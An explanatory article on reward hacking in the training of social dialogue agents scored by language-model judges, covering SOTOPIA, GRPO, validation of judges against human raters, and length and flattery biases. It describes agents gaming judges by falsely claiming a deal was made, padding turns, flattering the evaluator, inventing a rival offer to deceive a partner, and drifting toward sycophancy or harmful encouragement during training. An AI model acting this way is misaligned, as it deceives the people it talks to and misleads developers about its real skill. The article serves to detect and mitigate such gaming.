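# Reward hacking of language model judges that score social goal achievement

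## How a language model scores a social goal, and what it means to hack that score

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system raises the score used to train it without getting correspondingly better at what its designers wanted the score to measure. The usual examples come from robots and games. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes two of them: a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so shuts its cameras, and an agent in a racing game that circles to collect points and never finishes the race.

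The same thing can happen in conversation. Developers who train language models to bargain, persuade, comfort and cooperate need a score for each practice conversation. Paying people to read every conversation would be slow and costly, so the score usually comes from a second language model, the judge, which reads the transcript and rates how far the first model achieved its goal. The first model is called the agent (or, in reinforcement learning, the policy), whoever it talks to is its partner, and the private aim it pursues is its social goal. If the judge overrates a habit, such as writing long replies or talking confidently about a deal, training can teach the agent that habit instead of the social skill it was meant to learn.

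### One episode, from scenario to score

Most of the direct evidence comes from a role-play environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SOTOPIA*. They had GPT-4 draft 90 scenarios and 40 characters, then checked and corrected the drafts by hand. Researchers still train and test on it. For example, *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports SOTOPIA goal scores for agents that talk to models as recent as GPT-5.5.

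In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100, and another person is interested in buying it. The environment assigns each of them a character with an occupation, a personality and a secret. It gives the buyer the goal of paying $80 and the seller the goal of getting $90, and neither sees the other's goal. How much they see of each other's profile depends on their relationship. Friends see everything except the secret, and strangers see nothing.

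The two agents then take turns. On its turn an agent can speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave, and it writes out in free text what it says or does. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns, a limit that Zhou and colleagues chose because people normally finish these tasks within it. Between turns the environment only appends the latest action to the transcript. It doesn't simulate the patio, the chair or anyone's wallet. If the buyer writes that it counts out four $20 bills, that line enters the transcript, and only the partner's next reply can contradict it.

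The judge then reads the transcript. In the original work, the judge was GPT-4, following the same written instructions as the human raters. To score the goal under these instructions, it restates what the agent wanted, analyses how far the agent got, and gives an integer from 0 (minimal achievement) to 10 (complete achievement). The instructions include no scale for converting prices to scores, which matters for the chair because no price satisfies both sides. If they settle on $85, each misses its target by $5, and the judge has to decide whether that deserves an 8 or a 5.

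The goal score is one of seven that the judge gives each agent:

| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its social goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | How much new and important information it gained |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept its secrets and hidden intentions |
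| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship, or the agent's standing, got better or worse |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke moral rules or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost materially |

Scores for secrets and social rules can't be positive because Zhou and colleagues treat good conduct there as the baseline. People who train agents are most interested in the goal score, which is also where GPT-4's ratings of model-played characters tracked human ratings most closely.

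### From a score to training

Reinforcement learning uses such a score to train the agent by trial and error. The agent produces several replies to the same situation, each reply gets a score, and an update shifts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Then the cycle repeats. The agent receives only these scores, with no explanation of what good bargaining is, so it learns whatever reliably raises them.

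A common way of deciding which replies count as high is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the intuition as comparing several answers to a single question. The algorithm samples a group of replies, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes for each reply an "advantage":

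$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. If four replies to the seller's opening offer score 4, 6, 6 and 8, the mean is 6, the standard deviation is about 1.41, and the advantages are roughly −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

This arithmetic already determines which faults in a judge are dangerous. A judge that adds two points to everything raises the mean by two as well, so the advantages stay where they were. Uniform generosity misleads whoever reads the final score, but it does not steer training. A judge that adds a little to the wordier replies only is a different matter, since that bonus survives the subtraction. The division can then magnify it. Take four equally good replies that all deserve a 7, one of which gets 7.4 for being longer. Its advantage is about 1.73, which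 is more than the best reply earned in the previous example by being two full points better than average. So where the real differences between replies are small, the spurious ones can set the direction of training. (*DeepSeekMath* also adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. This slows the drift without distinguishing good changes from bad.)

Fractional rewards like 7.4 arise because the judge often does not supply the reward itself. A judge that needs the whole episode cannot rate a reply as soon as the agent makes it, so *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model trained to predict the judge's scores. GPT-4o first rated finished episodes and estimated how much each utterance had contributed. A much smaller model then learned to predict those ratings from the conversation so far, and GRPO used its predictions to compare 16 candidate replies at a time.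 An agent trained this way is scored by an imitation of the judge, which can carry over the judge's biases and add errors of its own.

Other setups train more directly on the judge's scores. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have GPT-5 score each participant on all seven dimensions when the conversation ends, and use the combined score as the reward. They also report that reward hacking was a practical problem. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) includes a baseline that uses plain GRPO on the goal score, with rewards from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

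Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO, trains a second network to predict how well things will go from the current point and compares the actual result with that prediction. Wang, Wang and colleagues prefer it for long conversations. The sixth turn may be hard bargaining in one episode and an apology in another, so a shared average is a poor baseline for both. With the same reward design, their PPO agent beat their GRPO agent by 9.9 percentage points in goal achievement when the partner was GPT-5.5. A judge model measured that gap, so it mainly shows that PPO is better at raising judged scores. An optimiser that raises those scores more effectively is presumably also better at finding the judge's weak spots.

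### What counts as hacking

Let $r^*$ denote what the developer actually wants and $\tilde r$ the proxy reward used in training. For the chair, $r^*$ is something like "the buyer really got the chair for about $80" and $\tilde r$ is the judge's goal score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality. Later, strong optimisation pushes the agent towards unusual outputs on which nobody tested the evaluator, and a high proxy reward can stop indicating real quality. A model serving as judge also passes on its own blind spots, so the agent learns to pursue that model's approximation of what people value.

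Definitions of reward hacking differ in strictness. Skalse and colleagues, who formalised the idea in 2022, count something as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy makes the true reward fall. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites their proof that, trivial cases aside, every proxy admits some exploit of this kind. The proof does not establish that a given training run will find one. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which a model hacks the reward if it earns a high proxy reward without meeting the true objective.

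The looser version fits social agents better. Suppose training lifts the judge's average goal score from 7 to 8, while careful human raters move from 6 to 6.2. Nothing got worse, so the strict definition does not apply, and yet four fifths of the reported gain is missing from the human ratings. Mixtures like this seem likelier than pure fakery, because an agent can learn some real skill and some inflation in the same run. Reward hacking in this sense is a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in the real outcome, and it comes in degrees. (Human ratings are only a stand-in for the real outcome, though usually the best one available; in Yu and colleagues' own evaluation people scored every trained agent lower than GPT-4o did.)

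### Three ways for the buyer to score 10

A high goal score can be suspicious for several largely unrelated reasons. Suppose the judge gives each of three buyers a 10.

The first buyer never persuades the seller to go below $90. In its last turn, it writes that it is delighted to have the chair for $80, thanks the seller warmly and leaves. The judge scores the conversation as if the buyer had bought the chair at that price. No sale took place, so the score is wrong, and this is reward hacking of the judge in the ordinary sense.

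The second buyer asks for $80 four times, and the seller, a language model that strongly tends to agree, accepts the fourth time. The judge correctly identifies the sale in the transcript, but the score doesn't show that this buyer bargains well, because a human seller might have kept refusing.

The third buyer invents a rival dealer offering the same chair for $70. The seller believes it and sells for $80. Yu and colleagues describe it as typical of social tasks that a misleading claim can secure a better deal. The goal score is accurate here too. The lie is objectionable, and the social rules dimension may penalise it, but even a more careful judge of goal completion would have to give a 10. A developer who wants honest negotiation has to change what the reward measures.

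Swapping one component at a time helps separate these cases. If a careful person rereads the same transcripts, the first buyer's score should drop sharply while the other two keep theirs. If a tougher seller replaces the original, the second buyer's score should drop. The liar's score may well stay high after both swaps. Yu and colleagues cover the first two problems with a single definition, under which reward hacking occurs when gains depend on a particular partner or evaluator, or do not carry over to people. This definition is a sensible checklist for testing but too coarse for repairing a reward, since a better judge does nothing about a partner who gives in too easily.

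The partner is therefore one of the conditions of any test, and it has a large effect on the score. One agent from Wang, Wang and colleagues, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reached its goal in 50.2% of episodes with a small Qwen model as partner and in 70.2% with the more capable GPT-5.5. Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect in 2023, when GPT-4 failed to find a mutual friend because its partner, Llama 2, kept ignoring the question. A partner is easy to exploit if it gives way too readily, which is different from being a weak model, since a weak model can just as easily wreck the conversation for both sides.

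### Why social goals are more exposed than mathematics

A program can usually check the answer to a mathematics problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a model rewarded only for final answers can still guess or fabricate its reasoning. But it does have to produce the right answer. Goals such as "persuade your friend to see a comedy" or "calm your sister down" have no answer key, so the reward depends entirely on the judge's opinion.

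That opinion is also a matter of degree. Zhou and colleagues told their human raters to give 0 for an unachieved goal, but a positive rating if the agent had made efforts towards it or had achieved it partially or even remotely. The judge's instructions likewise link higher scores to progress. This is fair to an agent that bargained well against a stubborn seller, but it also rewards visible effort, which an agent can put into words much more easily than it can get a concession from someone else.

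Many social goals concern the partner's state of mind, which is harder to check than the price of the chair. Yu and colleagues model the partner's goals, beliefs and emotions as hidden from the agent, which sees only the dialogue and its context. The judge has little more evidence than that when it decides whether a friend has really calmed down. It relies on the friend writing something like "thanks, I feel better", which a polite language model will write with very little prompting.

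Finally, the judge scores the agent on a text that the agent only partly wrote. Jiang and colleagues note that in buyer–seller scenarios one side's gain is the other's loss, so a rising score may reflect an opponent who concedes more easily. In cooperative scenarios, the score depends on which character is credited with the outcome. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a board-game episode in which a character called Ethan must speed up his friend Benjamin's play without spoiling the mood. When the untrained model played Ethan, Benjamin proposed a one-minute limit and Ethan agreed. Ethan's goal score was 0, because the solution had come from Benjamin. When the trained model played Ethan, he suggested a timer, Benjamin proposed ninety seconds, and Ethan accepted. This time the score was 1.0, the maximum on that scale. Benjamin named the limit both times, and the scores differ over who raised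 the matter first. That is a defensible reading of "achieving the goal", but there are others. A judge that scored only whether the game sped up could have given the passive Ethan the maximum, and an agent trained on that judge would have had little incentive to speak up.

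## Checking the judge against people before training

In the board-game episode, Ethan's score depended on whom the judge credited with the idea. People reading the same transcript might divide the credit differently, and a developer needs to know how often that happens before training an agent on such scores. The check belongs before training because the agent has not yet had a chance to adapt to the judge, so any disagreement with people reflects the judge's ordinary errors. The developer can also still easily rewrite the judge's instructions or replace it with another model.

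### Collecting the human ratings

The developer has the untrained agent talk to the partners it will meet in training, samples episodes at random from every kind of scenario, and asks several people to rate each one. With only one rater per episode, either the rater or the judge could be wrong when they disagree. The raters follow the judge's written instructions, because people with a different idea of success would disagree with the judge even if it made no mistakes. Nobody tells them which model played which character or what score the judge gave. The developer then checks whether the raters and the judge rank the episodes similarly and give the same average score, and measures how much the raters agree with each other.

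In 2023, Zhou and colleagues compared the original GPT-4 judge with human raters. They drew 200 episodes at random and recruited pre-qualified workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read an explanation of each of the seven dimensions, with examples of good and bad ratings. They then scored the characters on every dimension, using 11-point scales, and wrote their reasons. They did not know whether a person or a model had played a character. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and Zhou and colleagues compared its scores with the workers' average scores.

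The workers agreed with one another moderately, with a Randolph kappa of 0.503. This statistic corrects raw agreement for luck. If $P$ is the share of rating pairs that coincide and there are $k$ possible categories, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

so raters who choose at random get about 0 and unanimous raters get 1. With eleven categories, 0.503 would mean that two workers picked the same number about 55% of the time. (Kappa treats a 7 against an 8 as a plain disagreement, no better than a 0 against a 10, so it can make raters on a long scale look more divided than they are.)

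Zhou and colleagues computed Pearson correlations between the judge's scores and the human scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Dimension | Characters played by models | Characters played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
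| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | 0.22 | – |

Goal completion has the best result in both columns. Even so, a correlation of 0.71 means the judge's scores account for only about half of the variation in the human scores (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

A handful of disputed leaks can decide the 0.22 correlation for secrets, because nearly every episode must have scored 0 or close to it. In GPT-4's scoring, the four models averaged between −0.07 and −0.14 on a scale that runs down to −10. But GPT-4 also often gave higher scores than people did on secrets and social rules, which means it missed or excused lapses that they penalised. It was lenient across the whole study too, though more mildly. More than 74% of its scores lay within one standard deviation of the human score, and when it disagreed it was more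 likely to be too high than too low.

These numbers are dated and apply only to one 2023 version of GPT-4 under one set of instructions. The other models that Zhou and colleagues tried in a pilot could not produce meaningful ratings. Anyone who changes the judge or its instructions has to check it against people again.

### Order and level

A judge can put episodes in perfect order and still give a badly misleading average. Suppose that people and two judges score the same five episodes for goal achievement:

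| Episode | People's average | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| **Mean** | **5.2** | **7.2** | **5.2** |

Judge A adds two points to everything. Its correlation with people is exactly 1, as the formula makes clear:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(j_i - \bar j)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (j_i - \bar j)^2}}$$

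Here $h_i$ and $j_i$ are the human and judge scores for episode $i$. The formula subtracts the mean from each set of scores before comparing them, so the two extra points have no effect. Judge B has the right average, so a developer who checked only averages would find no fault with it, but its correlation with human scores is about 0.30.

Judge A is much the better of the two for training with GRPO, because a constant bonus cancels out there too. But the level of its scores still matters. A team that reports an average of 7.2 makes the agent sound fairly capable when people would call it mediocre. The scale also stops at 10, so a judge that is two points too generous has to give a 10 to every episode that people would rate 8, 9 or 10. The agent then gets no extra reward for turning a good outcome into an excellent one. The developer will also need the gap from before training to check for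 inflation later. If the judge is two points above people before training and three points above them afterwards, the extra point is a sign of inflation. Without the first measurement, the full three-point gap could have been there all along.

An overall gap of zero can still hide errors, since errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a judge might score bargaining episodes a point too high and comforting episodes a point too low. It helps to compute the gap separately by kind of scenario and by features that an agent could easily change, such as the length of its turns.

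### How well people agree with one another

Whether 0.71 is a good correlation depends on how noisy the human ratings are. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, even a judge that always gave the average score of a very large panel would be expected to correlate at only about 0.71 with a single rater ($\sqrt{0.5}$) and about 0.87 with the average of three. Zhou and colleagues reported their workers' agreement as a kappa, which does not convert into a correlation, so their judge's 0.71 could be close to the highest achievable value or well below it.

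One way around this is to have people score the same replies as the judge. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) did this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, though for a different task from SOTOPIA's. They used GRPO to train 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters to act as a therapy chatbot, a general advice chatbot and a political question-answering assistant in simulated settings. Half of the simulated users were happiest when the model encouraged a harmful plan or echoed their politics. A separate judge, GPT-4.1 mini, then scored how far each reply went along with them. To validate that judge, the three researchers rated 150 replies, 50 from each setting, on a scale from 1 to 5, without seeing which model had written each reply, at what point in training, or how the judge had scored it.

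They then left out each annotator in turn and compared both that annotator's rating and the judge's with the average of the other two. Suppose the three annotators rate a reply 2, 3 and 4, and the judge rates it 3. The averages are then 3.5, 3 and 2.5. The held-out annotators miss by 1.5, 0 and 1.5, while the judge misses by 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Because the annotators and the judge are compared with the same averages, a reply that is hard to rate is equally hard for both.

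Eshuijs and colleagues summarised the results with Krippendorff's alpha and Spearman's rank correlation. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the version they chose penalises differences in level. Alpha was 0.807 for the held-out person and 0.786 for the judge. Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, was 0.822 for the person and 0.831 for the judge. By these overall figures, the judge did about as well as another annotator would have.

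The results look less even when the settings are separated. On general advice, the judge scored higher than the held-out person on order (0.849 against 0.806) but much lower on alpha (0.640 against 0.796), because its average harm rating was 2.5 and the people's was 3.3. In the therapy setting the averages were 1.7 and 2.1, and on political questions they were nearly equal. Figures from 50 replies are noisy, but like Judge A, this judge ranks replies well and gets the overall level wrong, this time by rating harm too low.

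Eshuijs and colleagues argue that the offset has little effect on their conclusions because they track the difference in harm between replies to the two kinds of user, and a constant offset cancels out. This holds only if the judge is equally lenient towards both groups, which their ratings can hardly test. Only 8 of the 150 replies went to users who did not want harmful encouragement or flattery, and these were included because of a bug. I expect the leniency to differ, since the judge cannot rate a reply as less harmful than people do if people already consider it harmless.

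More seriously, Eshuijs and colleagues did not check the judge that supplied the training reward, a different model called Llama 3.1 8B, against human ratings. They compared it only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 3,300 replies. The rank correlation was 0.572, and the two models' scores were within one point of each other on a ten-point scale for only 12% of replies. (For the harm scores, the figures were 0.830 and 82%.) They attributed the low agreement to the subjectivity of the question, which was how pleased a particular user would be. But an agent adapts to the judge that supplies its reward, so a limited budget for human raters is best spent on checking that judge first.

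### Two results from 2026 that seem to conflict

Judges have improved since 2023, and one recent audit suggests that they now score social dialogue almost as people do. For *SocialRL*, Wang and colleagues had three annotators independently rate 100 dialogues, then averaged the ratings. The judge's scores correlated with these averages at 0.930 for goals and 0.946 for relationships. A second model, which scored single turns during training, reached a correlation of 0.816 on 497 turns.

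A month later came a much gloomier result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Arena*, a different team in spite of the names, tested four frontier models on 152 cases that experts had labelled. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max all matched the expert label between 43% and 45% of the time. Human annotators matched it 84% of the time. (With 152 cases the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the test cannot rank the four models.)

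The two teams gave their judges very different tasks. The *SocialRL* judge read a whole dialogue and answered yes or no to whether the agent had clearly achieved its goal. Its instructions were to find a quotation in which the other party confirms the goal, and to treat vague politeness as failure. The *Social Arena* judge read a short scene and two possible next replies, written by two different models. In one scene, Alex's start-up has just raised money, and he must answer Jamie, a former colleague who has been replying to work emails at 2 a.m. The judge had to decide which reply showed more social intelligence, and no line in the transcript settles that. It chose from four labels: the first reply is better, the second is better, both are good, or both are poor. If it called both replies good when the experts slightly preferred one, its answer was marked wrong, with no partial credit.

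Sampling matters too. A set of whole dialogues can include firm agreements and flat refusals, which are easy to tell apart, whereas two capable models answering the same line will often both write something acceptable. The same judge could do well on the first kind of material and badly on the second. Suppose its scores equal the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Across episodes whose true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, its correlation with the truth is

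$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.95$$

When the judge scores two replies that differ by half a point, the difference between its two errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. It therefore scores the better reply higher with probability $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.64$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

Both headline numbers have limits. The *SocialRL* audit reports only correlations, so it is unclear whether the judge was too generous on average or how closely the three annotators agreed. High agreement on a strict rule shows only that people and the judge apply the rule in the same way. For example, a partner who says yes under protest satisfies the rule, even if the developer did not mean that to count.

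In the full *Social Arena* dataset, 43.6% of votes went to the second reply, 39.2% to the first, and about 17% to the two kinds of tie. If the 152 cases have a similar mix, a program that always answered "the second reply is better" would also score about 44%. The models weren't necessarily guessing, though, because a judge that usually recognises the better reply but calls both good whenever the difference is small could get the same score. Breaking down how often each judge's labels match the experts' for each type of answer would separate the two explanations. The distinction is crucial for training because reversed preferences teach the model to write worse replies, while false ties slow its learning.

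The human annotators also had more guidance than the judges. Wang and colleagues gave them worked examples and written rules, including one against compromises that make a character look weak and harm it later, and another that penalises invented facts. The judges' prompt contained neither rule and illustrated the task only with a couple's argument. Some of the 40-point difference may therefore come from unequal instructions.

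The human figure of 84% probably also overstates how clear such cases usually are. Across the full dataset, all three annotators chose the same label in 39% of cases and exactly two did in 53%, so any two of them agreed about 57% of the time (or 62% without the three-way splits, which the team discarded). If randomly chosen annotators matched a fixed expert label in 84% of cases, two of them would agree at least 70% of the time. Presumably the 152 cases that experts cross-checked were easier than average, or their annotators were more careful.

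The *Social Arena* task is nevertheless more relevant to training with GRPO, because GRPO compares replies to the same situation, and many of them will be close in quality. A judge that has done well only on whole, varied episodes has passed an easier test. Developers can easily run the harder test by collecting several replies that the agent produces at the same point in a conversation, having people rank them, and checking whether the judge, or the reward model trained to imitate it, ranks them the same way.

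### Why agreement before training may not last

All these figures depend on who wrote the episodes. In Zhou and colleagues' table, the correlation for financial benefits fell from 0.62 to 0.34 and the one for believability from 0.45 to 0.27 when people instead of models played the characters, although the judge and its instructions stayed the same. Training also changes the model that writes the episodes. If the judge overrates some rare habit, training will probably make it more common.

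Suppose that 2% of an untrained agent's episodes contain a flaw that the judge overrates by four points. A validation sample of 200 episodes will include about four of them. They raise the judge's average score by only 0.08 points and barely affect its correlation with human ratings, so the judge passes the check. If training then raises the share of flawed episodes to 40%, the same flaw adds 1.6 points to the average, even though the judge is no worse than before. If a flaw occurs in only one in 200 episodes before training, there is a more than one-in-three chance that the sample won't include it.

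In the therapy setting tested by Eshuijs and colleagues, replies collected before training would have given human raters almost no harmful encouragement on which to test the judge. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began with no measurable difference in harm between the two kinds of user. The 4-billion-parameter model still showed none for the first half of training, but the difference then rose sharply until it exceeded that of the two smaller models in the family. For their own human check, Eshuijs and colleagues sampled replies throughout training and made those from roughly the last third three times as likely to be picked.

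A developer who has not started training has no such replies. The closest substitute is to add a flaw by hand to ordinary transcripts and check whether the judge's scores move in the same direction as people's. This covers only the flaws that somebody thought of, so the developer also needs fresh human ratings during training, on episodes from the current agent.

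## Longer turns and flattery

Length and flattery are natural choices for flaws to add to transcripts by hand, because an agent can write more or be nicer whatever its goal. Neither is reward hacking in itself, since a long turn may contain the argument that persuades the partner, and a compliment may be sincere.

### How longer replies earn more

A long turn gives the judge more to credit because visible effort raises goal ratings in SOTOPIA. A buyer who gives five reasons for a discount may score higher than one who gives a single reason, even if the seller ignores all five.

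Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small Qwen model to predict the next line of everyday conversations, a social task with no goal score. A second copy of the same model acted as judge and compared each predicted line with what the person had said. It awarded up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 for including all the information in the real line. The completeness score has no obvious penalty for extra material, so a reply that covers many possibilities is safer than a short one. Some replies offered several alternative lines in parentheses.

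The reward climbed to about 1.4 out of 2, and to 1.8 when the model reasoned before replying. Two annotators then compared 100 lines from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were which. The judge-trained models won none of the comparisons, while the untrained model had a win rate of 36.5%. Their replies were long and overly accommodating, with repeated affirmations and needless questions. Gandhi and colleagues tried adding a reward based on length, but this led to other exploits. All of the exploits worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which cost too much to use in training.

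### Sotopia-RL's word counts

The most suggestive figures from SOTOPIA itself come from Yu and colleagues, who counted words and turns for four agents. One was trained only to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. Another used Sotopia-π, an earlier method that adds training on the agent's own highly rated conversations. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning, one on the goal score alone and one on the goal, relationship and knowledge scores together. The last column shows the goal scores GPT-4o gave each agent on SOTOPIA's hardest scenarios.

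| Agent | Words per utterance | Turns per dialogue (limit 20) | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37.2 | 14.4 | 6.76 |
| Sotopia-π | 35.5 | 10.8 | 6.84 |
| Goal score alone | 51.8 | 19.4 | 7.21 |
| Three dimensions | 76.5 | 19.6 | 7.81 |

Yu and colleagues were looking for the opposite failure, in which training reduces an agent to short, templated replies that cut conversations off. They interpreted the higher counts as sustained interaction and richer contributions, which is plausible, especially for the last agent, because building a relationship and exchanging information both take words. A buyer that asks about the chair's history and explains why it wants the chair may well get a better price than one that keeps repeating a number.

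Alternatively, the judge, or the reward model that imitates it, may overrate long turns, and the agent may have learned to write them. If the agent takes half the turns, its output rose from roughly 270 words per episode after imitation to 750 after training on three dimensions. Conversations also averaged 19.6 turns, so nearly all of them continued until the environment stopped them, and some of those turns may have added nothing. Yu and colleagues' guidance for human raters includes a sample comment that a conversation "kept sounding like it was winding down but kept going". Padding would look like this, though the comment may not be about any of these four agents.

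The table fits both readings, because both predict that word counts and goal scores rise together. People also gave the last agent the highest goal scores, although their scores improved less than the judge's. Counting the distinct offers, reasons and facts in each episode would be more informative than counting words, which doesn't distinguish a new offer from a repeated thank-you. If these counts rise along with the word counts, the contributions are richer. If they stay flat, or if the two sides keep exchanging pleasantries long after they have settled the matter, the agent is probably padding.

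### People wrote less and scored higher

Even if a judge tends to give longer turns higher scores, length does not always decide the result. Zhou and colleagues had people play 20 of SOTOPIA's hardest tasks, both with GPT-4 and with each other. People used 16.8 words per turn and GPT-4 used 45.5. When people played with GPT-4, the GPT-4 judge still gave people a higher average goal score, 5.95 compared with 4.85 for GPT-4. People who played with other people scored 6.15. Human raters found a similar pattern.

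GPT-4 used many of its extra words to restate what its partner had just said before answering, whereas people usually answered directly. It also bargained worse than people did. With a target price of $454, it sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, so any concession took it over its target. A person with the same task opened at $400.

This rules out a length bonus large enough to hide the difference in bargaining, but a smaller one could still exist. If the judge gave GPT-4 half a point for its longer turns, people's real lead was 1.6 points instead of 1.1. The comparison also favoured people, since Zhou and colleagues had picked these tasks because they were difficult for GPT-4. Nobody had trained GPT-4 against this judge, and training with GRPO can magnify even a small bonus.

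### Comparing agents at equal length

To find out how much of a gain goes with length, a developer can compare episodes in which the agents wrote about equally much. Suppose an untrained and a trained agent each play the same 100 scenarios, and their turns average either about 40 or about 80 words in each episode. The numbers are invented:

| Words per turn | Untrained: episodes | Untrained: mean score | Trained: episodes | Trained: mean score |
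|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 6.6 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.6 | 80 | 7.9 |
| **All** | **100** | **6.8** | **100** | **7.7** |

Overall the trained agent leads by 0.9 points, but at either length it leads by only 0.3. The rest of the gap arises because the trained agent writes long turns much more often. With real data, where lengths vary continuously, a regression does the same job. Here it would give

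$$\text{score} = 5.6 + 0.025 \times \text{words} + 0.3 \times \text{trained}$$

where "trained" is 1 for the trained agent and 0 for the other. The trained agent averages 72 words per turn and the untrained one 48. The difference of 24 words accounts for 24 × 0.025 = 0.6 points, which leaves 0.3.

The 0.6 points may still be real. Perhaps the longer turns contained better arguments and sellers really did lower their prices, in which case controlling for length removes part of the skill that the developer wanted to measure. Some scenarios may both call for longer turns and be easier to score well on, so the regression should compare agents within the same scenario. The agents' turn lengths also need to overlap. If one agent always writes 77 words and another always writes 37, the adjustment depends entirely on the assumption that score changes linearly with length between those values.

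Shortening the transcripts tests more directly whether length raises the scores. Another model condenses each of the agent's turns to about 40 words, keeping every offer, reason, concession and promise, and leaves the partner's lines untouched. A person checks a sample for lost content. The judge then scores both versions. Since the same events happen in both, a drop from 7.9 to 6.9 in the trained agent's long episodes would mean the judge was giving higher scores for the extra words. If the scores stay near 7.9, the long turns probably went with better outcomes. The untrained agent's long episodes should go through the same process, because condensing may make any conversation read oddly and lower its score.

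### Penalising length during training

A developer can also reduce the reward for long replies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, did this in SOTOPIA after noticing that an early version of their reward produced lengthy answers without any real improvement in strategy. They multiplied the reward for progress towards the goal by

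$$r^l = \frac{\text{clip}\left(-\frac{\ell - 250}{75},\,-1,\,1\right) + 1}{2}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the answer in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and "clip" keeps the value between −1 and 1. An answer of up to 175 tokens keeps its whole reward, one of 250 keeps half, and one of 325 or more gets nothing.

The length factor can cancel the entire gain from achieving the goal. Before it is applied, an answer that makes no progress earns 0.5 and one that fully achieves the goal earns 1. A 250-token answer that fully achieves the goal therefore receives 0.5, the same as a 175-token answer that makes no progress.

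The agent nevertheless did well with the penalty. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed it, the agent's output rose from 647 to 1,617 tokens per turn, and its goal score on hard scenarios fell from 7.85 to 7.56. For a second agent, trained with ordinary GRPO, removing the penalty lowered the score across all scenarios from 8.87 to 8.59 but raised it on the hard ones from 7.44 to 7.56. The token counts include reasoning that the partner never sees, so they don't show how much longer the spoken answers became.

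These results give some support to the more charitable reading of Sotopia-RL. Wang, Li and colleagues trained with a Qwen judge and tested with GPT-4o, which Yu and colleagues also used for testing. If GPT-4o had a strong bias towards long turns, the agents without a penalty should have scored higher, but mostly they did not. However, Yu and colleagues also derived their training rewards from GPT-4o, so their agent had more opportunity to learn that model's biases.

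Penalizing only long answers can push an agent towards curt ones. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which trains models to reply as a real user would, allows a range of lengths around that of the user's actual reply. Outside the range, the penalty grows in proportion to how far the reply falls outside it, up to a cap, and is larger for replies that are too short. Social agents have no real reply to compare with, but a developer can set the range from episodes in which people played the same scenarios. Even a well-chosen range limits only how much the agent writes, so the agent can still fill its turns with compliments. If the judge still gives longer turns higher scores, the agent will probably write turns at the top of the range.

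### Praise for the partner and wording for the judge

Flattery can influence the partner, the judge or both, and the remedy depends on which. If the buyer praises the seller's taste and care of the chair, the seller may like the buyer more, and the buyer then deserves a higher relationship score. A simulated seller may also lower the price more readily than a person would. The remedy in that case is to test the agent with other partners rather than to improve the judge.

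Now suppose the buyer says that it has been patient and fair and that the conversation is going well. The seller still keeps the price at $90. If the goal score rises anyway, the wording has swayed the judge directly. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know a judge exists.

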